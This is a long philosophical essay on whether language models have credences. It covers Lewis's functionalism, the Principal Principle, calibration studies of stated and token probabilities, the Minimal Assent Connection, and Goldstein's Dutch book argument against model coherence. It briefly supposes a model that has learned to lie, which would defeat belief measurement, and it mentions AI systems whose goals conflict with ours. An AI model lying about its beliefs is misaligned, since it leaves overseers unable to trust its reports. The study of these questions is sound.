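In Lewis's last question, you are unsure of the chance of heads. Your credence is 27% that it is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be the weighted average of these chances, 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

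The rule for choice is the one that advised against eating the mushroom: pick the act with the highest expected utility.

An example combines the three rules. Suppose Ada has a credence of 0.5 that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5 and a credence of 0.5 that it is 0.8. She then sees eight heads and two tails. By the Principal Principle, if the tosses are independent given the chance, the probability of that sequence is 0.5^10, or about 0.00098, if the chance is 0.5, and 0.8^8 × 0.2^2, or about 0.0067, if it is 0.8. The rule for evidence then raises her credence in the higher chance to about 0.87. Her credence that the next toss will be heads becomes 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.76. If she values a pound equally whatever happens, she should now pay up to 76p for a ticket that pays £1 on heads, compared with at most 65p before she saw the tosses.

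### Whether the definition is circular

This account explains credence partly in terms of chance, but Lewis thought that we understand chance best through our opinions about reasonable credence. De Finetti went further and denied that objective chances exist. *De Finetti's Gambit* (Schwarz 2025) reconstructs his reasoning. Suppose that someone's credence in a sequence of coin tosses depends only on how many heads and tails it contains, not on their order, and that she can extend these opinions to sequences of any length. De Finetti proved that her credences are then exactly those of someone who is unsure of the coin's chance of landing heads, treats the tosses as independent given that chance, and learns by Bayes' rule. On his view, what we call an opinion about chance is just this symmetry in our opinions about outcomes.

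Utility has a similar problem, because we work out what people want from what they do and what they believe. Evidence seems to involve credence too, since calling clouds evidence of rain means that they make it reasonable to be more confident of rain. So we appear to be defining credence by three things that we understand only through credence.

The detective's story has the same structure. X is the person who gave Z the pipe, and Z is the person who got it from X. But the story also mentions an attic, a billiard room and a time of night, which the guests already understand, so they can work out who all three people are. Mass and force depend on each other similarly, because a force is what accelerates a mass. A physicist can still let the same stretched spring pull two lumps in turn, see that one accelerates half as fast, and conclude that it has twice the mass. Terms that a theory introduces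 together commonly get their meaning this way, and the circularity is harmless as long as enough of the theory is in terms we already understand. For credence, those terms describe what people see and do or, for a language model, the text it receives and the text or actions it produces.

The circle would be vicious if two different sets of states fitted the story equally well. Lewis held that the names would then refer to nothing. If we look only at bets on the weather, more than one set of states does fit, because Ada, Ben and Cleo all pay up to 60p for the ticket on rain although their credences differ.

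We can use the Principal Principle to tell the three apart. Suppose they all now accept a forecast that the chance of rain is 0.6. If they defer to it, each now has a credence of 0.6 in rain. If their desires haven't changed, Ada will still pay 60p, but Ben, who values a pound half as much in the rain, will pay only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.4), or about 43p, and Cleo will pay 75p. From these prices we can work out how much each of them values a pound in the rain, and then recover their original credences from the 60p each was first willing to pay. A researcher could try the same thing with a language model if she had separate reasons to think that it defers to the chances it is told about.

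If de Finetti is right that opinions about chance are only patterns in opinions about outcomes, deference to chance is not an independent constraint on credence. That would weaken this move but not ruin it, because we can still test for the patterns. For example, an agent who regards the order of the tosses as irrelevant should make the same prediction after eight heads and two tails in any order.

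### How near is near enough

Suppose the detective makes one mistake and puts Y in the attic at 11:17 instead of 11:37. Strictly, the story is then true of nobody, but we would still say that Y is Peacock. Lewis called this a near-realisation of the story, and noted that scientific theories are often nearly true of something but rarely exactly true. Allowing near-realisations helps the functionalist, since people violate all three rules. They misjudge evidence, believe that a fair coin is "due" to fall heads after a run of tails, and choose in ways that no utilities could explain.

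Lewis gave no measure of nearness, and probably no one could give a precise one. We can still distinguish a rough fit from none. If someone in Ada's position raised her credence in the higher chance from 0.5 to 0.7 instead of 0.87, she would be underreacting, but still responding to the evidence in the right direction. If a system's number changed just as much when a user retyped the question in capitals as it did for new evidence, its state would not track evidence. Between these cases there may be no fact about whether a system has credences, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with a little hair is bald.

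It is also unclear whether the rules describe how agents behave or how they ought to behave. The 1972 platitudes are causal claims that someone in a given state tends to act in a given way. The Principal Principle is about reasonable credences, and *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) states it as a claim about what "should be the case" at the beginning of an agent's life as a thinker. An irrational person would have no credences if all the rules were purely descriptive. But if they were all purely normative, anything could have credences, however badly it did on every test, because we could always call it irrational.

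Lewis avoided both results by making rationality part of the ordinary theory of mind. On his account, someone's beliefs and desires are mostly the ones that make sense of what she does and that someone with her history might reasonably have. She can sometimes break any of the rules, but if she broke all of them all the time, we would have no reason to ascribe credences to her. Similarly, someone who thinks a language model has credences can attribute some bad results to irrationality, but each time they do, they have less reason to ascribe credences to it.

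### Interpretationism

Some philosophers think beliefs don't require any particular kind of internal state. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that very simple creatures could meet this condition. Lewis is close to this tradition. In his 1974 essay *Radical Interpretation*, he asked how we could work out what a person believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about them. But his 1972 functionalism also requires internal states that cause the behaviour, which pure interpretationism does not.

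An interpreter has to work out an agent's beliefs and desires together. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote Robert Stalnaker's account, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. They apply this and related theories to "language agents", programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations, plans and goals. In 2023, Joon Park and colleagues built a simulated town of such agents running on GPT-3.5. One agent, whose description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that all these conversations would be very hard to explain without mentioning the goal.

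One worry is that interpretation ascribes beliefs too easily, since we could also explain a thermometer's reading by saying that it believes the room is warm. Daniel Dennett answered that a thing has beliefs only if ascribing them explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. A language model might fail this test for a different reason. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* allows that a model's internal states could carry information about the world while its behaviour was too disorganised for it to have beliefs and desires.

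In the Bergen example, an interpretationist would ask whether attributing some probability of rain and some set of aims to the model explains the 70%, the 55p and the rest of its behaviour better than supposing that it is reproducing the sort of text people write about the weather. The answer may depend on which entity she is interpreting. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend an approach that treats each conversation as an agent with its own beliefs and desires. Dung and Thormann (2026) leave open whether a model's mental states, if it has any, belong to running copies of the model, to threads of conversation or to something else.

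### Credences as beliefs about probability

The party planner's record consisted of sentences such as "the party is on 14 February", which have no degree of confidence attached. If such an agent is 70% confident of rain, its record presumably contains the sentence "the probability of rain is 70%". In *Belief about Probability*, Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) think that human credences are beliefs of this kind, and that belief itself does not come in degrees.

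The relevant probability is evidential probability, which is how well a body of evidence supports a claim. Suppose the toss of a fair coin decides whether a second toss will use a double-headed or a double-tailed coin. After the first toss, the chance of heads on the second is already 0 or 1, but if you don't know how the first toss came out, the evidential probability of heads is 1/2.

Part of their case comes from how we talk about belief. We say that Willem thinks there is a 90% chance of rain, and if he tells us so, we can believe what he told us. Telling doesn't come in degrees, so the 90% must belong to what he said, and therefore to what we now believe. Their account also offers a simple explanation of why credences should obey the probability axioms. On this account, someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain believes two things that can't both be true.

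Schwarz imagines an agent who bets on a claim while judging that the evidence is against it, which looks like a counterexample to Buchanan and Dogramaci's account. They reply that believing "the chance is high" is different from believing "the chance is high on my evidence", and that only the first has an essential causal connection to action. Schwarz answers that on their account a body of evidence still determines whether "the chance is high" is true, so credence remains too tightly linked to evidential support. Letting the truth of "the probability is 70%" depend directly on a probability function would help, but then the belief would no longer represent the world as being a certain way, and we may need the concept of credence to understand what kind of state it is.

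In *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, Lennertz (2025) defends the general approach against another case. Amy knows that her package has arrived if and only if the last digit of the prime number 2^82,589,933 − 1 is 1 or 3. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and she hasn't done the calculation, so her credence is 0.5. But she knows that her evidence settles the answer, so the evidential probability is either 0 or 1. (It is 1. The last digits of powers of 2 cycle through 2, 4, 8 and 6, and 2^82,589,933 ends in 2, so the prime ends in 1.) Amy doesn't believe that the evidential probability is 0.5, but she bets and plans as if it were.

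Lennertz proposes that Amy *accepts* that the probability is 50%. We accept a claim when we rely on it for some purpose without being committed to its truth, as when we use Newton's laws to work out where a water balloon will land. He leaves open whether this acceptance is a credence or is only easy to mistake for one.

If Buchanan and Dogramaci are right, the percentages that language models write matter more than they do on other accounts. A model would have a credence of 0.7 in rain if it believed its own sentence "the probability of rain is 70%", so we would only need to establish whether it believes the sentence. The probability that the network gives to the next word, however orderly, would not be a credence unless it was part of a representation of how probable something is. Lennertz's distinction also applies to models, for example when a user asks one to play a cautious forecaster.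 The model may then rely on a figure of 70% throughout the conversation, and whether it has a credence of 0.7 depends on whether mere acceptance is enough.

A functionalist need not reject this view. Lennertz says that thoughts about probability are credences only if they play the same role as credences. If they do, they may be what fills that role, in people or in models.

### Views that require consciousness

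Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing something involves being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, as well as to act and reason in certain ways. On his view, a being with only some of these dispositions is a borderline believer. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out, an artificial system without consciousness could therefore be at most a borderline believer. On a related theory of desire, wanting something to be true means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true. If that theory is right and language models feel nothing, they have no desires, so no credence of theirs could combine with a desire to produce a choice.

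Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that most theories of belief and desire require no such experience. They add that if advanced aliens contacted us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires without being sure whether they were conscious. The example is persuasive, but someone who ties belief to consciousness can reply that we would only be assuming that the aliens were conscious because they resembled us in other ways. If she is right, the behavioural tests that follow can't show that a language model has credences, but they could still show that it has something with the same effects.

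### What a state with this role predicts

If a model has a state that comes near enough to playing the role of credence, we can expect five things of that state. A state can play this role and still be badly calibrated, so accuracy is not one of the five, although *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* includes it among its criteria.

If the model's reports express credences, they should be coherent, because the rules for evidence and choice treat credences as probabilities. Its figures for rain and no rain should add up to about 100%, and it should never rate heavy rain as more likely than rain. The printed table of past averages passes this test even though it has no opinions. So does a program that writes 70% for rain and then subtracts that figure from 100 to get the chance of no rain. Asking each question in a fresh conversation rules out the subtraction, but a model that had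 memorised a consistent set of figures would still pass.

New evidence should also move the number in the right direction and by roughly the amount that the earlier conditional probabilities require, as in Ada's move from 65% to 76%. A calculator programmed with Bayes' theorem can do this perfectly, and a language model may recognise a textbook exercise and apply the formula without having any view about the coin. Evidence without numbers, such as a description of the sky, is harder to put into a formula, but a model could still pass the test by imitating how forecasters' figures change in its training text.

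A model that is told the chance of an outcome, and has no inadmissible evidence about it, should give that chance as its probability. This is the easiest test to pass without credences, since a program that copies the percentage from the question will get it right. Lewis's coin questions are harder for such a program. It may copy the 86 heads in 100 tosses instead of the 50% chance, nothing in it would make it drop the 50% when a witness reports how the coin landed, and it cannot copy the answer of 62% because that figure is not in the question. A program with the Principal Principle written into it would answer all of them correctly, and a language model's training data probably included discussions of the principle.

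The model's actions should change with the probability it reports. If evidence raises its credence in rain, it should pay more for a ticket that pays a prize if it rains, and be readier to recommend an umbrella. Changing the prize should affect its choices but not its probability. The main danger is that the model writes "70%" and then works out its choice from that written figure, as it could from one supplied by a user. A researcher can rule this out by asking for the decision in a conversation where no probability appears. Even then, the model may have learned separately what careful people say about rain and what they do about it.

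Finally, if a single state produces the stated percentage, the yes-or-no answers, the ticket price and the advice about umbrellas, they should all imply roughly the same probability once we allow for known distortions, such as the temperature setting or a dislike of gambling. Agreement alone doesn't establish a credence, because a table with one stored figure for each question and all its paraphrases would also agree completely, and separate habits learned from the same texts might agree too. A better test is to supply new evidence and see whether all the answers change together, because a fixed table can't change and we have no particular reason to expect separate habits to change by the same amount. Disagreement between conversations is harder to interpret, because each conversation may be a separate agent.

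Each of these impostors fails some of the other tests. An engineer could try to pass them all by building a program that stores one number for how likely rain is, revises it by Bayes' theorem, sets it equal to the chance of rain whenever that is known, and uses it in every report and decision about rain. A functionalist would say that this number plays the role of a credence and is therefore one. Someone who thinks credences require consciousness would say that it is a very good imitation. The five tests could not settle which of them is right.

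## Stated probabilities and next-token probabilities as evidence

Researchers who attribute credences to language models mostly rely on the percentages that models write and the probabilities that models assign to words such as "yes" and "true". Keeling and Street claim that most of these researchers mean it literally when they call a model "75% confident", rather than as a manner of speaking. This leaves open whether models have credences and whether the usual methods would detect them.

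### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

Researchers support their statements about a model's confidence with measurements, which suggests they think there is something to measure. They don't seem to use "confidence" as shorthand for next-token probability, because they speak of a model's confidence that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, not just its confidence that one word follows another. Keeling and Street argue that researchers also mean more than a number that engineers tune until it is useful, whatever it represents, because researchers say they want models to be honest, including about their own internal states. Amanda Askell and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2021 that it isn't enough for a model to imitate "a seemingly humble and honest expert", which they would have no reason to say if all they wanted was a well-tuned number.

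Some researchers do retreat from a literal reading of "beliefs" when challenged. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (Jessica, 2026) recounts a talk about medical decisions by language models, in which an audience member objects to the word. The speaker answers first that beliefs help to infer the scoring rule behind the models' answers, and then that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either. The first answer treats a belief as a term in a calculation. This example is consistent with Keeling and Street's claim, which is only about what researchers generally mean.

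If talk of a model's credences is literal, it is false unless the model has credences. Keeling and Street take credences to be real states that, together with desires, cause behaviour. They also take them to be the same kind of state that people have, not just a similar kind. Their best argument that models have such states is an inference to the best explanation. Some models can move around a simulated environment by typing commands such as "move left", and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are would explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language that happen to suit the task. Signals inside the network that separate true sentences from false ones don't establish credences either, because they need not come in degrees. They need not even be beliefs, since a desire that happened to correlate with the truth would give the same signal.

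### The debunking worry about self-reports

Keeling and Street look for indirect evidence of credences and set aside what models say about their own confidence. When a colleague says she is 70% sure of something, her words are evidence of her credence because people don't usually say this unless they are about 70% sure. But a language model learned to write from text in which people say how sure they are, so it would produce "I'm about 70% sure" in suitable places whether or not it had any credences. Since the report is equally likely either way, it is not evidence for or against a credence. Keeling and Street leave open that such reports might be evidence in the right circumstances.

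Both later joined two other philosophers in criticising arguments of this type. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes arguments that a model's history makes a mental state superfluous as an explanation from arguments that its history rules the state out. The worry about reports of confidence is of the first kind. Such an argument works only if the explanation without mental states competes with the one that includes them and is the better of the two.

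Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that explaining a model's output by next-token prediction usually competes with explaining it by credences. We can explain what a person does by her neurons and also by her beliefs. "It was trained to predict the next token" describes a task and leaves open how the network carries it out. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a network might well have learned some logic. Similarly, it might have developed a state that tracks how likely its answer is to be right, because that helped it predict text. They also doubt that the next-token explanation is better because it is simpler. It fits any output, so we can't use it to predict which one we'll see. If a model's 70% expresses a credence, however, the number should fall when contrary evidence arrives, and the model's choices should change with it.

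These replies work well against the claim that models can't have beliefs because they only predict text, but less well for reports of confidence. Grzankowski and colleagues concede that training on people's descriptions of their experiences plausibly fully explains why models describe experiences, and that this explanation competes with the hypothesis that the models are conscious. The training text is also full of first-person reports of confidence, so a critic can ask why the same concession doesn't apply to them. Grzankowski and colleagues would answer that belief is a less demanding state than consciousness. On Jerry Fodor's account, for example, a belief is an internal state with a content and the right causes and effects. This lower standard makes it easier for a model to have credences, but it doesn't show that the sentence "I'm 70% sure" comes from one.

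If a language model only copied its confidence reports from human writers, the numbers would be high where people are generally sure and low where they are not. Suppose a model knows a lot of obscure botany but often gets long multiplications wrong, whereas most people would trust their own multiplication if they had a pencil. If the model reports high confidence about the botany and low confidence about the multiplications, its reports must depend on something about the model itself, not just on how sure people are. Confidence reports are therefore better evidence if they track the model's own errors, which is one reason to look at calibration.

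### How well calibrated the numbers are

Early results were encouraging. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers were true or false, and used the probability a model assigned to "true" as its confidence. The same year, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words or numbers. In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that the percentages stated by chatbots trained on human feedback were better calibrated than the probabilities the chatbots assigned to their answers.

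Later comparisons gave conflicting results. According to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), Ni and colleagues found in 2024 that token probabilities were better for less common questions, while Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers was better than a stated percentage. The paper itself found that which method does better can change with how one measures, even when the answers are the same. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral on causal judgements, logical fallacies and probability puzzles. The models strongly overstated their confidence, and token probabilities only partly explained the confidence they stated. When asked to reconsider, they often changed their answers, and their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first. The paper concludes that these models had no "internally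 coherent sense of confidence".

Small models still do badly when simply asked to state their confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites results on chat-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. These models stated close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. The spread of their next-token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so the models contained information about their errors that their stated percentages didn't reflect.

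Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer have problems too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for such models before and after further training meant to improve their calibration. One of its methods combines stated and next-token probability. After the model writes "0." to begin stating its confidence, the researchers average the ten possible next digits, weighting each by its probability and counting it as the middle of its range. If a model gave probability 0.6 to the digit 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, its confidence would be 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.76.

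On questions unlike those in the training, this method's Brier score, where lower is better, fell from 31.2 before training to 22.8 after it. Writing 50% after every answer would score 25, so the method did worse than that before training and only a little better afterwards. On questions like those in the training, the models already ranked their answers fairly well. They gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 84% of the time before training and about 88% afterwards.

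The researchers also sampled several answers to each question and averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the most common answer. They measured the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The training reduced this gap from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of question, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on unfamiliar ones.

### How far the numbers agree

Keeling and Street object that a stated probability is only one of several figures the model might have written, so even if the model has a credence, it is a matter of luck whether it reports it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) gives some idea of how much these figures vary. A model answered questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again in a fresh run where the same questions came with the answers already filled in. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.63, so one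 set accounts for about 40% of the variation in the other. This is well above chance but weak for two reports of what should be the same opinion. Some of the difference may come from the change of set-up, since judging an answer just after working it out is a different task from judging one already supplied.

Stated and next-token probabilities also differ from each other. In a review of this research summarised in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Steyvers and Peters found a persistent gap between the two, with stated probabilities less reliable and more often overconfident. Answer frequency, a third measure, often differs from both. If a model has one credence about each question, at most one of these methods measures it without distortion, and the calibration results don't show which. The best calibrated number might be the wrong one, because an overconfident model's credences would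 be badly calibrated.

### Why calibration does not settle the matter

Suppose a model's output includes "95%" whenever it gives the height of a mountain, and the height is right 60% of the time. An engineer could write a small program that replaces "95%" with "60%" before the user sees the answer. The answers would then be perfectly calibrated, but the model would be unchanged, including any credence of 0.95 it had.

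Further training builds the correction into the network, where it is harder to interpret. *ConfTuner* (2025) trains models to put the highest probability on whichever confidence level, from 0 to 100, best matches whether their answer was right. A model could learn from this to recognise and report its own uncertainty, or it could learn, much as the program did, to give a figure of about 60 for answers about mountain heights. Either model would pass the same calibration test if the test questions resembled the training questions. The weaker results on unfamiliar questions suggest that the training teaches at least some rules like the one about mountain heights, although people's calibration also gets worse outside their own subject.

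Calibration on unfamiliar questions would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the probability depends on something that generally correlates with being right. A functionalist would still want to know whether the same thing guides the model's behavior.

### From the probability of "yes" to a credence

Multiplying the probabilities a language model gives to each token in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence. This number measures how likely the words are to appear in a text, so it can't be the model's credence in what the sentence says. A sentence of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, has a probability of 0.8^50, or about 1 in 70,000, however obviously true it is. Adding a clause makes the number smaller. Two sentences with the same meaning usually get different probabilities, and a popular falsehood may get a higher one than an obscure truth.

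Hofweber and colleagues propose a way round this, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They put the proposition into the question "Is it the case that p?" and look at how likely the model is to agree. In the Bergen example, suppose the model gives these (invented) probabilities to the ways in which its answer might go:

| Answer to "Is it the case that it will rain in Bergen tomorrow?" | Probability |
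|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 |
| Other ways of agreeing, such as "yeah" and "indeed" | 0.13 |
| "No" | 0.05 |
| Other ways of disagreeing | 0.02 |
| Anything else, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot..." | 0.20 |

The probability of "yes" alone is too low to be the credence, because it leaves out the other ways of agreeing. Adding these gives 0.73, which is also too low, because a fifth of the probability goes to answers that avoid the question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore compare agreement with disagreement and ignore everything else:

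cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of agreeing and ds(p) the total probability of disagreeing. Here this is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.07), or about 0.91. Since nobody can list every way of agreeing, they suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice, which gives 0.60 / 0.65, or about 0.92.

The definition doesn't guarantee coherence. If the researcher asks whether it is the case that it will *not* rain, the model might agree with probability 0.12 and disagree with probability 0.68, for a credence of 0.15. Added to its credence of 0.91 that it will rain, that makes 1.06, when coherent credences would add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues welcome this, because a definition that made every model coherent would make it impossible to discover that one was irrational.

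Keeling and Street consider almost the same formula and reject it, because "yes" and "no" are not the only answers that express an opinion. A model may also give some probability to "probably", "perhaps" or "unlikely". If "yes" has a probability of 0.70 and "probably" has 0.12, there is no obvious way to combine them into one number. Assigning a number to each word doesn't help much, because people interpret the words differently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* notes that people asked what "possible" means split between figures near 0% and near 50%. Keeling and Street also point out that "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can get different probabilities of "yes", and that it is arbitrary to prefer one wording.

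Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out answers such as "I am quite sure that p". These answers describe how strongly the model believes p, and if they helped define the credence, we couldn't check whether the description matches it. Excluding "I am quite sure" for this reason is reasonable, but excluding "probably" is less so. Suppose a cautious model assigns 0.97 to "probably", 0.02 to "yes" and 0.01 to "no". The formula gives a credence of 0.67, based entirely on two answers that the model would rarely produce.

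A simpler problem is that a model's probability of saying "yes" may not match its credence. A weather forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain, asked to answer only yes or no, would say "yes" every time, because that is more likely to be right, so her probability of saying "yes" would be close to 1. A model trained to give the best answer it can would presumably do the same. This could explain why the model in Bergen writes 70% but gives "yes" a probability of 0.91, and if so, the 0.91 isn't its credence. Hofweber and colleagues say that, other things being equal, a more confident model is more likely to answer "yes". That may be true, but it supports only ranking the model's beliefs by strength, and the formula requires the probability of "yes" to equal the credence. They also accept that the formula won't work for a model that has learned to lie, since it measures only the beliefs that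 a model's answers reveal.

### Which models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues hold that the same incoherent numbers can be a failure of rationality in one model but not in another. A belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. If a model has only learned to predict text, its internal states are there to predict text, and a false picture of the world would not be defective if it did this better than a true one. They conclude that such states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world. This argument, that a model's history rules out beliefs, is the other kind of debunking argument that Grzankowski and colleagues describe.

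Further training that rewards answers partly for being truthful can give a model's internal states the function of being true, and so make them beliefs. Connecting a model to a camera might have the same effect, as might training it on text that someone selected because it was true. Training it on text that merely happens to be true isn't enough.

A model with this aim has a reason to be coherent, which Hofweber and colleagues take from the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose that a model gives credence 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. Whether or not it rains, the sum of the squared errors is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are more accurate in either case, with a sum of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever happens, and that no set is certain to be more accurate than a coherent one. A model that aims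 only to match its training text has no such reason to be coherent, because that text contains contradictions. If half the people writing online assert p and the other half deny it, a good predictor should reflect both.

This makes incoherence hard to interpret in the models people use, which learned first from contradictory text and later from rewards for truthfulness. An inconsistent pair of answers might be a lapse of rationality or an accurate reproduction of contradictions in the training text. The rewards may also be only loosely connected to truth, since human raters reward what they believe, as Hofweber and colleagues admit. A functionalist may not want to give training history so much weight. If two networks had the same internal states with the same causes and effects, but only one had been rewarded for truthfulness, it would be strange to say that only that one had credences.

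### Goldstein's argument that next-word predictors must be incoherent

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models can't be coherent even if their next-token probabilities are. He assumes that these probabilities respect meaning. For example, the probability of "yes" to "Is A true?" equals the probability of "no" to "Is A not true?". He then shows that the coherence is lost when the probabilities are turned into answers. In his simplest cases, the model always gives its most probable answer.

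Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether Norway will win a certain race, 0.4 when asked whether Sweden will, and therefore 0.8 when asked whether one of the two will. It will answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to the third. Some philosophers don't mind this inconsistency, because they think asserting something is only giving one's best guess.

Asking the model for probabilities doesn't help. Suppose it divides its confidence among three hypotheses about how likely each result is. We can think of these as three forecasters, each perfectly coherent, whose views appear in the training text.

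| | Weight | Norway wins | Sweden wins | One of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Model's most probable answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

On the first two questions, the three hypotheses give different answers, and the first hypothesis's answer is the most probable, at 0.4. On the last question, the second and third hypotheses both give 30%, and their combined probability is higher than the first's. The model therefore outputs 30%, 40% and 30%, although the last figure should be the sum of the other two. A person with the same doubts about the chances who followed the Principal Principle would give the weighted average of the hypotheses' answers to each question, and the last average would equal the sum of the other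 two.

If the model sets betting prices in the same way, anyone can make a guaranteed profit by betting against it. Goldstein imagines a casino where a winning ticket pays $100. The model buys a ticket on Norway for $30 and one on Sweden for $40, then sells a ticket on "one of them" for $30, which leaves it down $40. If either country wins, the $100 it collects on one ticket cancels the $100 it owes on the ticket it sold. If neither wins, no ticket pays. The model loses $40 either way, so the three bets are a Dutch book.

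Goldstein finds the same structure in preferences. Suppose a model must choose between pairs of actions and gives a probability of 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Then A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, each with probability 0.6. If the model always picks the more probable answer, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Majority votes in a committee can produce the same kind of cycle. If the model will pay a little for each swap, someone can keep selling it swaps around the cycle until its money runs out. Choosing answers at random according to their probabilities is worse, because the model can then give contradictory answers even to the same question.

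Goldstein thinks this counts against ascribing beliefs and desires to models. People's choices are inconsistent too, but we can often explain them as attempts to get what they want, with some noise or a known bias. He says a model's inconsistencies are better explained by the model following its token probabilities.

### Models trained by reinforcement or reasoning before they answer

Goldstein calls reinforcement learning from human feedback irrelevant to his argument, since a model trained this way still chooses its words from a probability distribution. But his argument also requires that distribution to be spread over several hypotheses. He argues that it will be, because the training text contains many views and training penalises extreme predictions. Both reasons concern learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning has a different objective.

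Suppose a model is trained with a penalty equal to the squared error of its forecasts. By the weighted average, Norway wins 21% of the time in the situation above. The expected penalty is 0.21 × 0.7² + 0.79 × 0.3² = 0.174 for writing 30%, and 0.21 × 0.79² + 0.79 × 0.21² = 0.166 for writing 21%. Training that minimized the penalty would make the model write 21% every time, and 25% and 46% for the other two questions. ConfTuner's training, which also rewards figures for fitting the facts, pushes in this direction. Real training never reaches this ideal, and a reward for pleasing the user might not push towards coherence at all. A model trained by reinforcement learning is therefore no longer guaranteed to be incoherent, though it still may be.

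Reasoning before answering weakens the argument further, even for a model that only predicts text. Suppose the model writes down the three hypotheses, assigns their weights and calculates 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 20. The only likely next token is then "21", so predicting the text accurately also produces a coherent forecast. Goldstein grants that a powerful model can be coherent within one conversation, because if the prompt already contains the answers 30% and 40%, the only sensible continuation is 70%. He concludes that each conversation might contain its own agent, while the underlying model would still be incoherent.

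Goldstein's argument then applies only across conversations, where different runs may start from different hypotheses or weights. If separate runs gave 22%, 26% and 45%, someone could still make a Dutch book against the model, but it would lose $3 instead of $40. By Goldstein's standard, small scatter around stable figures is compatible with having beliefs. How much real models' answers scatter is an empirical question. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that language models do fall for Dutch books and money pumps, but that intervention can reduce these failures. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) finds that a single inferred degree of belief predicts the answers of highly capable models well. Goldstein suggests that people might someday use money pumps to take resources away from AI systems whose goals conflict with ours, but it would be unwise to rely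 on this if further training can shrink the losses.

Goldstein has another objection to reading credences off next-token probabilities, which doesn't depend on exploitability. Beliefs cause actions by combining with desires, but a model produces a word because the word is probable, and no desire enters at that step. He admits that credences and desires could combine earlier in the network to determine the token probabilities. The probability of "yes" would then be one of the credence's effects. In the Bergen example, the 0.91 determines how often the model says "yes" when asked about rain, but the Minimal Assent Connection gives us no reason to expect that it also determines what the model will pay for the ticket.

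## Tests of coherence

If a language model has credences and reports them accurately, its stated probabilities should come close to obeying the probability axioms. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's answers with each other, without knowing what will happen. One of the best developed measures of how badly a set of answers violates the axioms comes from betting.

### The Dutch book theorem

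According to the Dutch book theorem, an agent who values bets by their expected payoff, and whose credences violate the axioms, will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* proves this one axiom at a time. For the addition rule, if A and B can't both be true, an agent with a credence of 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B should have a credence of 0.6 in "A or B", but this agent's is 0.5. She will pay 40p for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true and 20p for a similar ticket on B, and she will sell one on "A or B" for 50p. She is then 10p down. As in Goldstein's casino example, she can't win the money back, because the tickets she bought always pay exactly what she owes on the one she sold. If her credence in "A or B" were too high instead, she would lose by selling the first two tickets and buying the third. The proofs for the other axioms are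 easier. Someone with a credence of 2 in a claim would pay up to £2 for a ticket that can't pay more than £1, and someone with a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth would sell a ticket on it for 90p and be certain to owe £1.

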